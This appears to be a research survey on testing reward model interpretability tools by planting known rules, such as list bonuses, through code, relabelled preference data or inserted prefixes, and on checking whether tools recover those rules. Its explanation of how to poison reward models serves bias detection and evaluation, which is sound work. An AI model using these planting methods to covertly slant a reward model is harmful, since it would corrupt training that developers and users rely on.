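# Testing reward model interpretability tools on models with planted decision rules

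## Reward models, planted rules and what counts as recovery

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judges because a language model in training produces far more text than people could read. They train the reward model on a limited number of human comparisons between responses, then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model tends to learn whatever the reward model favours, including things nobody wanted. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) lists several attributes that earlier work found reward models favour, including length, formatting, invented facts and flattery.

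Researchers build interpretability tools to expose such preferences. One way to test a tool is to plant a known preference in a reward model and check whether the tool finds it.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models begin as language models. Developers replace the last layer, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, with a "head" that has one output. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, Nadaf (2026) writes the head as r = w·h + b, where h is the model's final internal state (4,096 numbers in the models he studied), w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant.

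The training data are triples: a prompt, the response that people chose and the response they rejected. Training fits the scores to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the sigmoid by giving each response a positive strength s, so that a beats b with probability s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r(a)) gives the sigmoid of r(a) − r(b).

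Suppose response a scores 2.0 and response b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model gives an 82% chance that a person prefers a. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. The loss is 0.20 if they chose a and 1.70 if they chose b. If they chose b, training narrows the gap between the two scores and eventually reverses their order.

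Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. Only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt are meaningful, because adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change any of the training comparisons. Real models therefore score on very different scales. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) put the same question to ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, and the average score for a one-word answer ranged from −30.4 in one model to 16.6 in another.

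A gap of 1.5 points between two responses could come from a clearer explanation, a politer tone or a bulleted list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing scores reveals which response the model prefers but not which features drive the difference. The head can be written on one line, but the features that determine the score are computed in the many layers that produce h.

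### Why an ordinary reward model has no answer key

Suppose a tool reports that a reward model favours bulleted lists. A researcher can test this by adding lists to a few hundred responses and checking whether the scores rise. If they do, the report is at least partly right, but the test does not show whether "lists" is the right description or what the tool missed.

Wang and colleagues ran into the first difficulty with Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model. On prompts about made-up events, their method indicated that the model gave higher scores to responses containing a brief quotation attributed to a named official. They then tested a broader description, specific but false details of any kind, and found that such details also raised the score, by 2.5 points on average. The quotation finding could be correct or a special case of the real rule, and nobody can tell which because the model's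 real rules are unknown. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would this change your answer?* that explanations of language models have the same problem, because the true causes of a behaviour are usually unknown and so no one can check an explanation against them directly.

A planted rule supplies the missing key. Take a reward model and add a fixed bonus of 1 point to any response that contains a bulleted list:

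planted score = clean score + 1 if the response contains a bulleted list, + 0 otherwise.

The model with the bonus is the planted model, and the same model without it is the clean model. If a response with a bulleted list ties with a plain one in the clean model, the planted model gives the one with the list a 73% chance of winning, since the bonus adds 1 point and sigmoid(1) is 0.73. A plain response that leads by 1.5 points in the clean model is still favoured over a rival with a list, but its chance of winning falls from 82% to 62%. A tool that examines the planted model should identify the bulleted list as something the model rewards, and anyone can check whether it did. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, recommends benchmarks of this kind for interpretability tools in general.

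The key must describe what the model does, which may differ from what the experimenters intended. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the labels in the data from the features that influence the model's output. These are the same when experimenters add the bonus in code, outside the network, but may differ when they train the rule in through slanted comparisons. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a reward model trained on data slanted towards the keyword "AI". On 1,000 new prompts, responses with the keyword averaged 5.84 and similar responses without it averaged 5.23, but the keyword version won only 76.9% of the pairs. It would have won every pair if the responses had been otherwise identical and the model had added a fixed bonus for the keyword. Either the pairs differed in other ways or the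 model had learned something less consistent than a fixed bonus.

### The tools

Black-box tools use only inputs and scores. The most direct is counterfactual rewriting, in which a language model rewrites a response to change one attribute and, as far as possible, nothing else. Wang and colleagues define a reward model's bias strength for an attribute as the average score with it minus the average score without it, over many such pairs. With perfect rewriting, the list model's bias strength for lists would be exactly 1 higher than the clean model's. In practice, turning a paragraph into bullets also shortens the sentences and drops connecting words. *RATE* (2024) demonstrates the problem by rewriting each response to change the attribute, then rewriting the result to change it back. The original distribution of scores does not return, which shows that the rewriting changed more than the target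 attribute. *RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, so that both texts include the changes the rewriter tends to introduce.

Rewriting requires someone to suggest the attribute. In hypothesis search, a language model does this. It reads sampled responses with their scores, proposes attributes that might explain the scores, and revises the ones that survive testing on counterfactual pairs. Wang et al. run this as an evolutionary loop. He et al. also train the proposing model on the test results.

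Christian and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, so they needed no hypothesis about what a model would favour. A token is a word, part of a word, an emoji or a piece of code. Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000. They call the highest-scoring tokens optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal. A 2-billion-parameter model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", an obscure coined word. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The smaller model's lowest-scoring tokens were slurs and words for violence, while the larger model's were mostly broken code but included "homosexuals". In most of the ten models, more common words scored higher. Changing "greatest" to "worst" did not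 fully reverse the ranking, because some tokens scored low on both questions and a few scored high on both.

The authors also compared the models with 1.8 million human choices from a website where visitors rank things and people against each other. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a model and the humans, and 0.55 between two models. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of roughly 7,500 items in the human ranking, but 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. A gap that large is hard to explain by sampling, even though the website's visitors are not a representative sample.

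This search covers every single token, but it does not show what rule produced the scores. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups score low because they appear so often in the rejected examples of safety training. This is plausible, but without an answer key it remains a conjecture. Some of the preferences may predate the reward training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the values of ten reward models differed according to the language model they started from. The search would also fail to distinguish the planted model from the clean one in the running example, because a bulleted list takes more than one token. The 2025 study did extend the method to longer strings with a gradient-guided search, as a proof of concept.

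White-box tools read or change what happens inside the network. Attribution measures how much each part of the input contributed to the score. Many versions compute this from gradients; *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines it as the change in reward when one token is replaced with a padding token. This definition is sound, but it can mislead on the list model. If a response has three bullets and one is blanked out, the response still contains a list and keeps the bonus. The same is true of each of the other bullets, so the planted rule contributes nothing to any bullet's attribution. Nadaf applies attribution to the network's internal parts instead, splitting the score exactly into a sum of their contributions, and warns that a part's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it.

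*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases, including length, flattery and overconfidence, in five reward models and found that simple linear changes to the models' internals could reduce some biases but not others. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some attribute. A probe for lists would very likely succeed on the clean model too, because a model's activations can encode the presence of a list even if the model doesn't reward it.

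Sparse autoencoders can be used without naming an attribute in advance. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes how a second network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary that has many more features than the activation has dimensions. People or a language model then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *SAFER* (2025) used this method to identify safety-related features in a reward model. Ideally, the method would find a feature in the list model that activates on bullets and raises the score more than it does in the clean model.

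### Four levels of recovery

"The tool found the rule" can mean at least four things.

| Level | What the tool must deliver | Correct answer for the list model |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Notice that something is wrong | This model has an unusual preference |
| Feature | Name what the model responds to | Bulleted lists |
| Exact form | State the rule and its conditions | A fixed bonus, for any bulleted list, on every prompt |
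| Prediction | Forecast scores on new inputs | Adding a list raises the score by 1 |

Detecting a planted rule is easier than naming the feature it depends on. If the planted and clean models rank some of a thousand response pairs differently, experimenters can detect the rule without knowing that it involves lists. Naming the feature is harder, partly because many descriptions are almost right. "Structured formatting" includes lists but is broader, and "longer responses" may only be correlated with them, so experimenters need to decide before the test which descriptions will count.

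A tool that reports "bulleted lists" may still have the rule wrong, because that answer doesn't specify whether the bonus grows with the number of bullets, whether numbered lists earn it, or whether it applies to every prompt. In real models, a preference can depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting attributes on Skywork-V2-8B and found that the model favoured only bold type over 512 varied prompts, but also strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides. The claim that this model likes lists is therefore true only for the how-to requests. Karvonen and colleagues found a related gap in descriptions of language model activations. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the real effects.

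Someone who knows the exact form of a rule can still be wrong about the size of the bonus. If they know that every list earns a fixed bonus but think it is 3 points when it is 1, they will wrongly predict that adding a list to a response trailing by 1.5 points makes it win. Karvonen and colleagues test explanations entirely by prediction, which they call counterfactual simulatability. In one of their cases, a language model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts. The explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error, which implies that neutral names should fix it. With "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. *Pando* (2026) also scores tools by prediction, using language models that contain a known decision tree.

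Good prediction does not guarantee the other levels of recovery. If responses with lists also tend to be long, a formula based on word count will predict many of the list model's preferences without mentioning lists. A fair prediction test therefore has to include short responses with lists and long responses without them. He et al. report a similar gap for an ordinary reward model. Their best explainer reached 91.6% on predicting its preferences, but only 48.4% of the proposed behaviours changed the score as expected both when added and when removed.

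### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of planted rules that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its reported rules that are correct. Suppose experimenters plant one rule in each of ten models, and the tool reports three candidate rules per model. If the planted rule is among the candidates for eight of the models, recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and precision is 8 out of 30, or 27%. A tool that reports every possible formatting quirk will have high recall but low precision.

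Precision is harder to measure than recall on reward models. The planted model has preferences besides the planted one, and the answer key does not cover them. For example, if the tool reports that the list model also favours bold type, that may well be true. Counting all 22 unmatched candidates as errors therefore gives a pessimistic estimate of precision, and testing each candidate on counterfactual pairs would give a better one.

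A false alarm is a report of a planted rule where there is none. The false alarm rate is easiest to measure on clean models, as the share of them in which the tool reports a rule. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tested language models with planted preferences for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. In about a quarter of sessions, the automated auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted, and in about 60% of those sessions it reported nothing else. Flagging a model whenever any session finds a preference would raise the false alarm rate considerably. If each session had a one in four chance of a false alarm, five independent sessions would produce at least one 76% of the time. *Distill to Detect* instead counts how many sessions agree on the same preference. That helps, but the nuclear finding also recurred across sessions, and only the same audit on a clean model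 would show how often it appears with nothing planted.

Few studies have tested interpretability tools directly on reward models. Nadaf calls the study of their internal mechanisms "almost non-existent". Wang and colleagues injected a list bonus, among other rules, in a toy check of one stage of their method. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tried sparse autoencoders on several reward models, including one that its makers had deliberately poisoned. Most other results where the correct answer is known, including *Pando* and *Distill to Detect*, concern language models. Some of these results may not carry over to reward models, because an auditor can question a language model about its preferences and read the reply, while a reward model returns only a number.

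## Planting a rule and checking that the model learned it

Experimenters can plant a rule by adding a bonus to the model's final score, altering preference data and retraining, fine-tuning the model on examples of the rule, or training it on documents that describe the rule. The method determines where the rule ends up, and a tool can only find a rule in the part of the system it examines.

### Four planting routes

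The easiest way to plant a rule is to add a bonus outside the network. A few lines of code run the reward model, check the response against a regular expression (a text pattern that matches, say, lines beginning with a dash) and add 1 point to the score if it matches. Wang and colleagues planted their list bonus this way. The planted rule is known exactly, but the planted and clean models have identical weights and activations, so a probe or a sparse autoencoder would give the same output on both. This method can therefore test only black-box tools.

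To plant a rule through preference data, experimenters take pairs in which one response has the feature, change some labels so that the response with the feature is preferred more often, and train the reward model on the relabeled pairs. They can also keep the labels and edit the text, for example by inserting a phrase mostly into chosen responses. Either way, training puts the rule in the weights, where experimenters can look for it with white-box tools. However, they are less certain of the rule, because they control the training data but not what the model learns from it.

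Fine-tuning on examples trains the model on inputs paired with the correct outputs, which is how *Pando* planted its decision trees in language models. The equivalent for a reward model would be to train the network to output the clean score plus the bonus, which moves the list rule from code into weights. This should control the size of the bonus more tightly than preference labels do, since the training data include target scores and not only winners. For conversational behaviours, the examples are conversations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in a language model with 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.

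They also planted the same behaviours with documents. They trained the model on 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which it had displayed the behaviour, and it then began to behave as the texts described. This puts a description of the rule into the weights along with the behaviour, and a tool may pick up the description. The method is also hard to use on reward models, because learning from documents means predicting the next word, which a reward model can't do once its last layer has been removed. Experimenters would have to train the language model on the documents, then convert it into a reward model and check that the described rule affects the scores at all.

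| Route | Where the rule ends up | Tools it can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added to the score | In code outside the network | Black-box only | Whether the detector matches the feature |
| Altered preference data | In the weights | Black-box and white-box | Which rule the model learned, and how strongly |
| Fine-tuning on examples | In the weights | Black-box and white-box | Whether the rule holds on unfamiliar inputs |
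| Documents about the rule | In the weights, with a description | Black-box and white-box | Whether the description changes the scores |

Among planting methods that alter the weights, the choice of method can affect how easily interpretability tools detect the rule. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small language models, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that the versions showed each habit about equally often, but white-box tools still detected the habit far more easily in some versions than in others. Working the habit into the model's original preference training often made it harder to detect than adding it to a finished model. A tool's success on one planted model may therefore depend partly on the planting method. For reward models, this is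 a reason to alter the original preference data and train from the start, which is also closer to how real preferences arise.

### How much relabelling produces how large a bonus

Take pairs that are equal in every respect except that one response has a list, and suppose the list wins a share p of them. If the model gives lists a lead of g points, its average training loss on these pairs is

−p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g)), where σ is the sigmoid.

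The slope of this loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. Solving for g gives

g = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the list wins 90% of the pairs, the gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 points.

The list originally wins half of these evenly matched pairs. Suppose the experimenters pick 40% of the pairs at random and mark the list as the winner in each. The list now wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 of the pairs, and the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85. Only 20% of all the labels change, because the list had already won half of the pairs they picked. In general, marking the list as the winner in a randomly chosen share f of the pairs gives a gap of ln((1 + f) / (1 − f)), so the 1-point bonus from the running example requires an f of about 46%.

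If they relabel every pair so that the list always wins, the formula has no finite answer, and the gap keeps growing until training stops. *RRM* (2024) comes close to this case, since it added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of chosen responses and to no rejected ones. The size of the resulting preference then depends on the length of training and other settings as well as the data.

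A less obvious problem is that real pairs are seldom evenly matched, so relabelling the same share of them does not always add the same bonus. If the plain response is better by 1.5 points, the list wins 18% of the time. Relabelling 40% of such pairs as wins for the list raises this to 51%, equivalent to a bonus of about 1.5. If the list is better by 1.5 points, the same relabelling raises its win rate from 82% to 89%, equivalent to a bonus of only 0.6. A reward model gives each response one score and cannot vary the bonus with the response it is compared with, so it will learn some compromise between these values. Experimenters who want a fixed bonus should draw each new label at random, using the win probability implied by the clean model's scores plus the bonus.

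Editing the text avoids the problem. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the same "Sure" prefix on 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. If the insertions are independent of each other, the probability that only response a in a pair has the prefix is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when a is the chosen response and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it is the rejected one. The prefix therefore raises the odds that a was chosen by a factor of 16, however good or bad the two responses are. When both responses have the prefix, or neither does, the odds don't change. A fixed bonus of ln 16, about 2.8 points, for having the prefix would have exactly the same effect on the odds.

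### What makes a planted rule easy or hard to find

A fixed opening phrase is about the easiest feature to plant and to find, because it has one form and one position, and a regular expression detects it without error. A feature like condescension is harder because it takes many forms. The experimenters would need a classifier to identify it, and the classifier's mistakes would become part of the ground truth.

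Models also learn some features more easily than others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran the most direct planting experiment on reward models. They removed responses with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which a response with one of these patterns beat a response without it. They tested each model on 200 response pairs that were identical except for the pattern. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 88% for bold type and from 51% to 77.5% for lists. When they planted both patterns in equal amounts, bold type tended to dominate, so they used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs.

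A rule's strength depends on the size of its bonus relative to the other differences between responses. Suppose the clean model's score gaps between two responses follow a bell curve around zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a 1-point bonus makes the list response win 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, the list response wins 69% of the time, and a tool has to detect the rule among much larger effects. Because reward models use such different scales, reporting a bonus in standard deviations is more informative than reporting it in points. Experimenters can also weaken a rule after training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, average the weights of a planted language model with those of the original, and adjust the strength of the behaviour by changing the mixing proportion.

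Frequency is how often the feature appears in the training data. It affects the bonus in practice because a model trained on few examples of the feature may stop short of the best fit. In theory it should have no effect, since pairs without the feature contain no evidence about the bonus. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) varied frequency and direction separately in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They inserted "Yes, you are right." into 20%, 40% or 80% of training pairs. In one set of models, the phrase had a 70% chance of going into the chosen response and a 30% chance of going into the rejected one. When they added the phrase to the rejected responses in a test set, the accuracy of a standard reward model fell by 2.1 points at the 20% frequency, 1.8 at 40% and 6.7 at 80%. Only the model at 80% clearly followed the rule, though the intended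 rule was the same in all three. Zhang and colleagues needed far less data for lists. Adding pairs that made up 0.14% of the training set, at most about 100, raised the win rate from 51% to 71.5%. Their added pairs always favoured the list, whereas nearly a third of the insertions by Li and colleagues went into the rejected response.

Adding a condition to a rule makes it harder to find because it lowers the rule's average effect. If a list earns one point only on how-to questions, which make up 5% of the prompts, the average effect of a list over all prompts is 0.05 points. A tool that samples general prompts would probably miss the rule.

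The clean model's existing preferences can completely hide a planted rule. If the clean model takes 1 point off for lists, a planted bonus of 1 point makes the planted model neutral. A tool that correctly reports no preference for lists would then disagree with the answer key. The experimenters should therefore measure the clean model's preference first and decide whether the key describes the planted model's total preference or only its difference from the clean model.

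### The rule specified and the rule learned

In most preference data, responses with lists are longer than responses without them. A reward model that trains on pairs in which lists win could reduce its loss by rewarding lists, by rewarding length, or by doing some of both. Suppose the list responses average 100 words more. A bonus of 1 point for a list and a bonus of 1 point per 100 words then fit a typical training pair equally well, and the two rules differ only on unusual pairs:

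| Pair | Lead if the model learned lists | Lead if it learned length | Lead if it learned half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, 300 words, against plain, 200 words | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| List, 200 words, against plain, 200 words | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| List, 200 words, against plain, 300 words | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Plain, 300 words, against plain, 200 words | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

If the planted rule was to prefer responses with lists but the model learned to prefer longer responses, a tool that correctly reports length will fail the test, while a tool that reports lists only because they are a well-known bias will pass.

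*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that seems to have learned a substitute for the intended rule. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. In the training questions, the four always came from the same category, such as fruit, so "choose whatever is not fruit" always gave the right answer. On questions built around other categories, the model often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

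Models can also learn preferences that the training data don't appear to contain. Li and colleagues trained a standard reward model on data in which the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The model's scores still rose with length on a separate benchmark (correlation 0.53). This is weaker evidence than a test on matched pairs, because a correlation can't separate the effect of length from that of other features of longer responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for several stylistic features, which had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

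The best remedy is to include short responses with lists and long responses without them in the training data, so that the rule isn't correlated with its proxies. A rule about bold type needs less care because removing the bold doesn't change the words.

### Manipulation checks

Even careful data don't guarantee the intended rule, so experimenters need to test the model before they run any tool on it.

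At a minimum, the experimenters set aside some of the altered pairs and check that the model prefers the right response in them. *Pando* kept only language models that were right more than 95% of the time, but the same threshold would be wrong for noisy preference labels. If lists win 70% of evenly matched pairs, a model that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with only 70% of the labels. High held-out accuracy also can't rule out that the model learned a proxy for the rule, because held-out pairs have the same correlations as the training pairs. In the table above, they would nearly all resemble the first row.

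Counterfactual pairs isolate the feature. The 200 pairs that Zhang and colleagues built for each pattern are a good example to follow, though they reported only win rates. A win rate is the share of pairs in which the response with the pattern scored higher, so it doesn't give the size of the bonus. As with the keyword in *Alignment Tampering*, a fixed bonus of any size would win every otherwise identical pair, so putting 88% into the formula for g would be a mistake. The average score gap and its spread are more informative. A fixed 1-point bonus should produce a gap close to 1 on every pair, while a wide spread means that the rule depends on something the experimenters did not specify. Experimenters should also test near misses, because none of the prefix experiments described here establishes whether the model learned to reward the exact words "Yes, you are right." or any agreeable opening,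 and a tool would have to give a different answer in each case.

Inputs on which the rule and its proxy disagree provide the clearest evidence. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, trained small reward models to judge whether shoe reviews were positive or negative. In the training set, the positive reviews mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. They then weakened this link in steps until it reversed. In the worst case, a standard model's accuracy fell to 31%. A model that had merely failed to learn the task would have stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, so this one was evidently following colour and size. In a second experiment, they planted "Yes, you are right." in answers to factual questions, and worst-case accuracy was 47%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing and is therefore much weaker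 evidence of a specific rule.

Comparing a planted model with a clean one shows how much of a preference the planting caused. Zhang and colleagues' baseline model still preferred bold type in 57.5% of pairs, although they had removed the pattern from its training data. With 200 pairs, chance alone moves a win rate by about 3.5 points either way, so this preference is small but probably real. The bold-type model exceeded an even split by 38 points, and planting therefore accounts for about 30 of them.

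The clean model has to match the planted one in everything except the rule, or other differences can affect the comparison, as the experiment of Yang and colleagues illustrates. Their standard reward model was right on 59.2% of test pairs after training on the prefixed data, 11.4 points below a model trained and tested on unaltered data. In the altered test set, each response had a 30% chance of carrying the prefix, so exactly one response had it in 42% of pairs. Even if the prefix had decided all of those pairs, the model would still have got half of them right, and its overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 8.7 points. Something else probably caused the rest of the drop. One possible cause is that Yang and colleagues started from a language model they had already trained to use the prefix.

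Li and colleagues use a better control. They trained one model on data where the phrase appeared in 80% of pairs, but equally often in chosen and rejected responses. This gave it as much exposure to the phrase as the planted model, without training it to reward the phrase. Adding the phrase to rejected responses lowered this model's accuracy by 1 point, compared with 6.7 points for the planted model. The same change raised accuracy by 8.4 points in another model, whose training data usually had the phrase in the rejected response. General damage to the model can't easily explain why the direction of the effect matched the direction of the planting.

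The experiments by Li, Yang, Ng and their colleagues, and the one in *RRM*, all tested methods for removing biases, so their checks mostly measure whether a planted feature lowers accuracy. Such checks can show that a rule is present, but not its exact form. Li and colleagues report that a standard model preferred bold type in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. These figures, and those for two other methods in the same comparison, are identical to ones Zhang and colleagues had published a year earlier, so they should not count as an independent replication.

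Studies of language models add two further checks. One tests for leakage, which is the behaviour appearing where it should not. Szablewski and colleagues measured each habit on unrelated prompts and found it in 0.14% of responses on average. For a rule about how-to questions, the equivalent test adds lists to answers to other questions and confirms that the planted model's scores change no more than the clean model's.

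The other check is whether planting the rule damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed 11 earlier studies that planted behaviours in language models. All 11 reported how often the behaviour occurred, but only four clearly reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation. When they tested 80 of the *Pando* models, conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's level. Most of the loss disappeared when they retrained the models on the same rules using preference pairs instead of examples. For a reward model, the natural test is accuracy on ordinary preference pairs that don't involve the planted feature, because a model that has become poor at judging everything else no longer resembles the models the tools are meant for.

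If a model fails one of these checks, the experimenters can retrain it or keep it and rewrite the answer key to match what it learned. They need to finalize the key before they see any tool's output. Otherwise, they might see a tool report "length" and conclude that the model had learned a length rule.

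## Finding planted rules from inputs and scores alone

A black-box tool must propose attributes that might matter and measure how much each one changes the score. Wang and colleagues automated both steps and tested the first on rules they had planted.

### Bias strength and the judge

For an attribute A, the bias strength described earlier is

R(A) = average of [score of the response with A − score of the response without A],

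where the average runs over many prompts and several counterfactual pairs for each prompt. An attribute is a description in words together with a yes-or-no test of whether a text fits it.

A positive bias strength is not necessarily a fault, since people also like many of the things reward models favor. The authors therefore have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge the same pairs. They call the attribute a bias only if R(A) is above zero and the judge prefers the response with the attribute in fewer than half of the pairs.

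This definition could cause the method to miss a planted rule. If the judge prefers lists in 60% of pairs, the method will discard the list rule however strongly the planted model rewards it. One solution is to replace the judge with the clean model and look for attributes on which the clean and planted models differ. The authors note that their set-up can compare any two models this way.

### Propose, test and mutate

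The search starts from 20 handwritten topics, such as Python debugging or questions about made-up events, which a language model expands into sets of prompts. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters write the responses, and the reward model scores them. Another language model then reads several responses to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that could explain the order. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, because it might then repeat well-known ones. The scores it sees are also reversed, so that the responses the reward model scored highest look like the worst ones and the language model looks for faults in them.

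After merging near-duplicates, the search has 64 candidate attributes for a topic. In each of five rounds, it estimates every candidate's bias strength on a small batch of prompts and drops candidates with a low bias strength or a high judge score. Of the rest, it keeps those that best combine a high bias strength with a low judge score. A language model then writes four variations of each remaining candidate for the next round. The search tries 320 attributes per topic and ends with ten.

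The five-round search did better than a three-round search, which did better than a single round that tested all 320 attributes at once. However, each version was run only once, and only six topics produced any results.

### Three rewriters and two corrections

During the search, GPT-5 mini does all the rewriting. For the final ten candidates, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also rewrite responses, and the prompts are ones not used in the search. If a score rises because GPT-5 mini tends to add some phrase, the effect should shrink when the other two models rewrite the same responses. Habits that all three share would still affect the result.

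Testing many attributes also produces false positives. If ten attributes had no effect, testing each at the 5% level would still give at least one positive result about 40% of the time. The authors therefore multiply each p-value by the number of attributes tested (the Bonferroni correction) and require the result to be below 0.05 for both the reward model and the judge. Usually zero to five candidates per topic pass, and the authors then remove duplicates and any that people would not object to.

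The authors then test the remaining attributes more strictly on a third set of prompts. They calculate a separate p-value for each rewriter and require evidence from at least two of the three. To do this, they take the middle p-value, double it, and multiply by the number of candidates, which was 17 in their full results. If the three p-values are 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.3, the result is 0.0002 × 2 × 17 = 0.0068. This is below their threshold of 0.01, so the attribute passes even though the third rewriter's p-value is not significant.

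### The recall test

To see what the method might miss, the authors planted rules based on three attributes that a regular expression can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", containing section headers, and containing a bulleted or numbered list. They used one ordinary reward model as both the reward model and the judge. When a response had the planted attribute, they added a bonus b to its reward model score and subtracted b from its judge score. They also added random noise from a bell curve to both scores, to represent everything else that affects a score.

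For the "Sure" rule, they fixed the bonus b and increased the noise. The language model still proposed relevant attributes when the noise was much larger than the bonus. They interpret this as a sign that the language model was not strictly proposing attributes that separate high scores from low ones. "Certainly!" is a conspicuous way to open a response, and a language model might mention it whatever the scores are. Setting b to zero would show how often that happens.

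They then chose combinations of rule and topic in which the attribute was rare, common or nearly universal in the sampled responses. Recall was highest when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it. This is because a fixed bonus b adds b²q(1 − q) to the variance of the scores when a share q of responses has the attribute. The added variance is 0.25b² when half of the responses have the attribute, but only about 0.05b² when 5% do. Rare attributes are also often missing from the responses to a prompt. If the language model reads six responses per prompt and 5% of responses have the attribute, 74% of prompts will include no example of it.

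Each condition had only ten trials, so a result of seven out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. More seriously, the test covered only the first step, in which the language model proposes attributes, and left out the rewriting, the mutation and the significance tests. If the first step proposed the right attribute 80% of the time and the later steps kept it 70% of the time, the whole method would find 56% of planted rules. The recall test also doesn't measure precision or how accurately the method measures b.

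### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The full method produced 17 candidate biases, from seven of the 20 topics, when run on Skywork-V2-8B, which was then first on the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2. In the final test, ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and offering a silent version of every idea for a TikTok video.

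The authors were most surprised by a candidate from the topic of political opinions, which was putting triple spaces between words. None of the sampled responses had this attribute, so the first step could hardly have proposed it. The search reached it by mutation, starting from a single response with a typo:

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Share of pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
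| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so a search based only on bias strength would probably have dropped them. They presumably survived because the judge penalised them even more clearly. In a later test of triple spaces on 240 prompts from each of the 20 topics, the reward model favoured them in most, but not all, of the topics where the prompts were conversational and called for plain text.

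This example makes the recall test harder to interpret. Mutation can find attributes that the first step misses, so the full method may have better recall than the test suggests. But mutation found this bias through a lucky typo, and nobody knows how many similar biases it missed. The 13 topics without results may contain no biases, or they may contain biases that the search didn't reach.

The ten significant results are good evidence that the rewritten responses score higher than the originals, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, as the invented quotations described earlier illustrate.

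### Why a rewrite changes more than one attribute

Some side effects of rewriting come with the attribute itself, such as losing connecting words when a paragraph becomes a list. Others come from the rewriter's habits. *RATE* reports that GPT-4o corrected typos nearly every time, whichever attribute it was supposed to change. The attribute may also not suit the text. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, the result asked whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

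*RATE* corrects for the rewriter's habits by rewriting twice and ignoring the original's score:

- If the original has the attribute, remove it and then restore it. The effect is score(restored) − score(removed).
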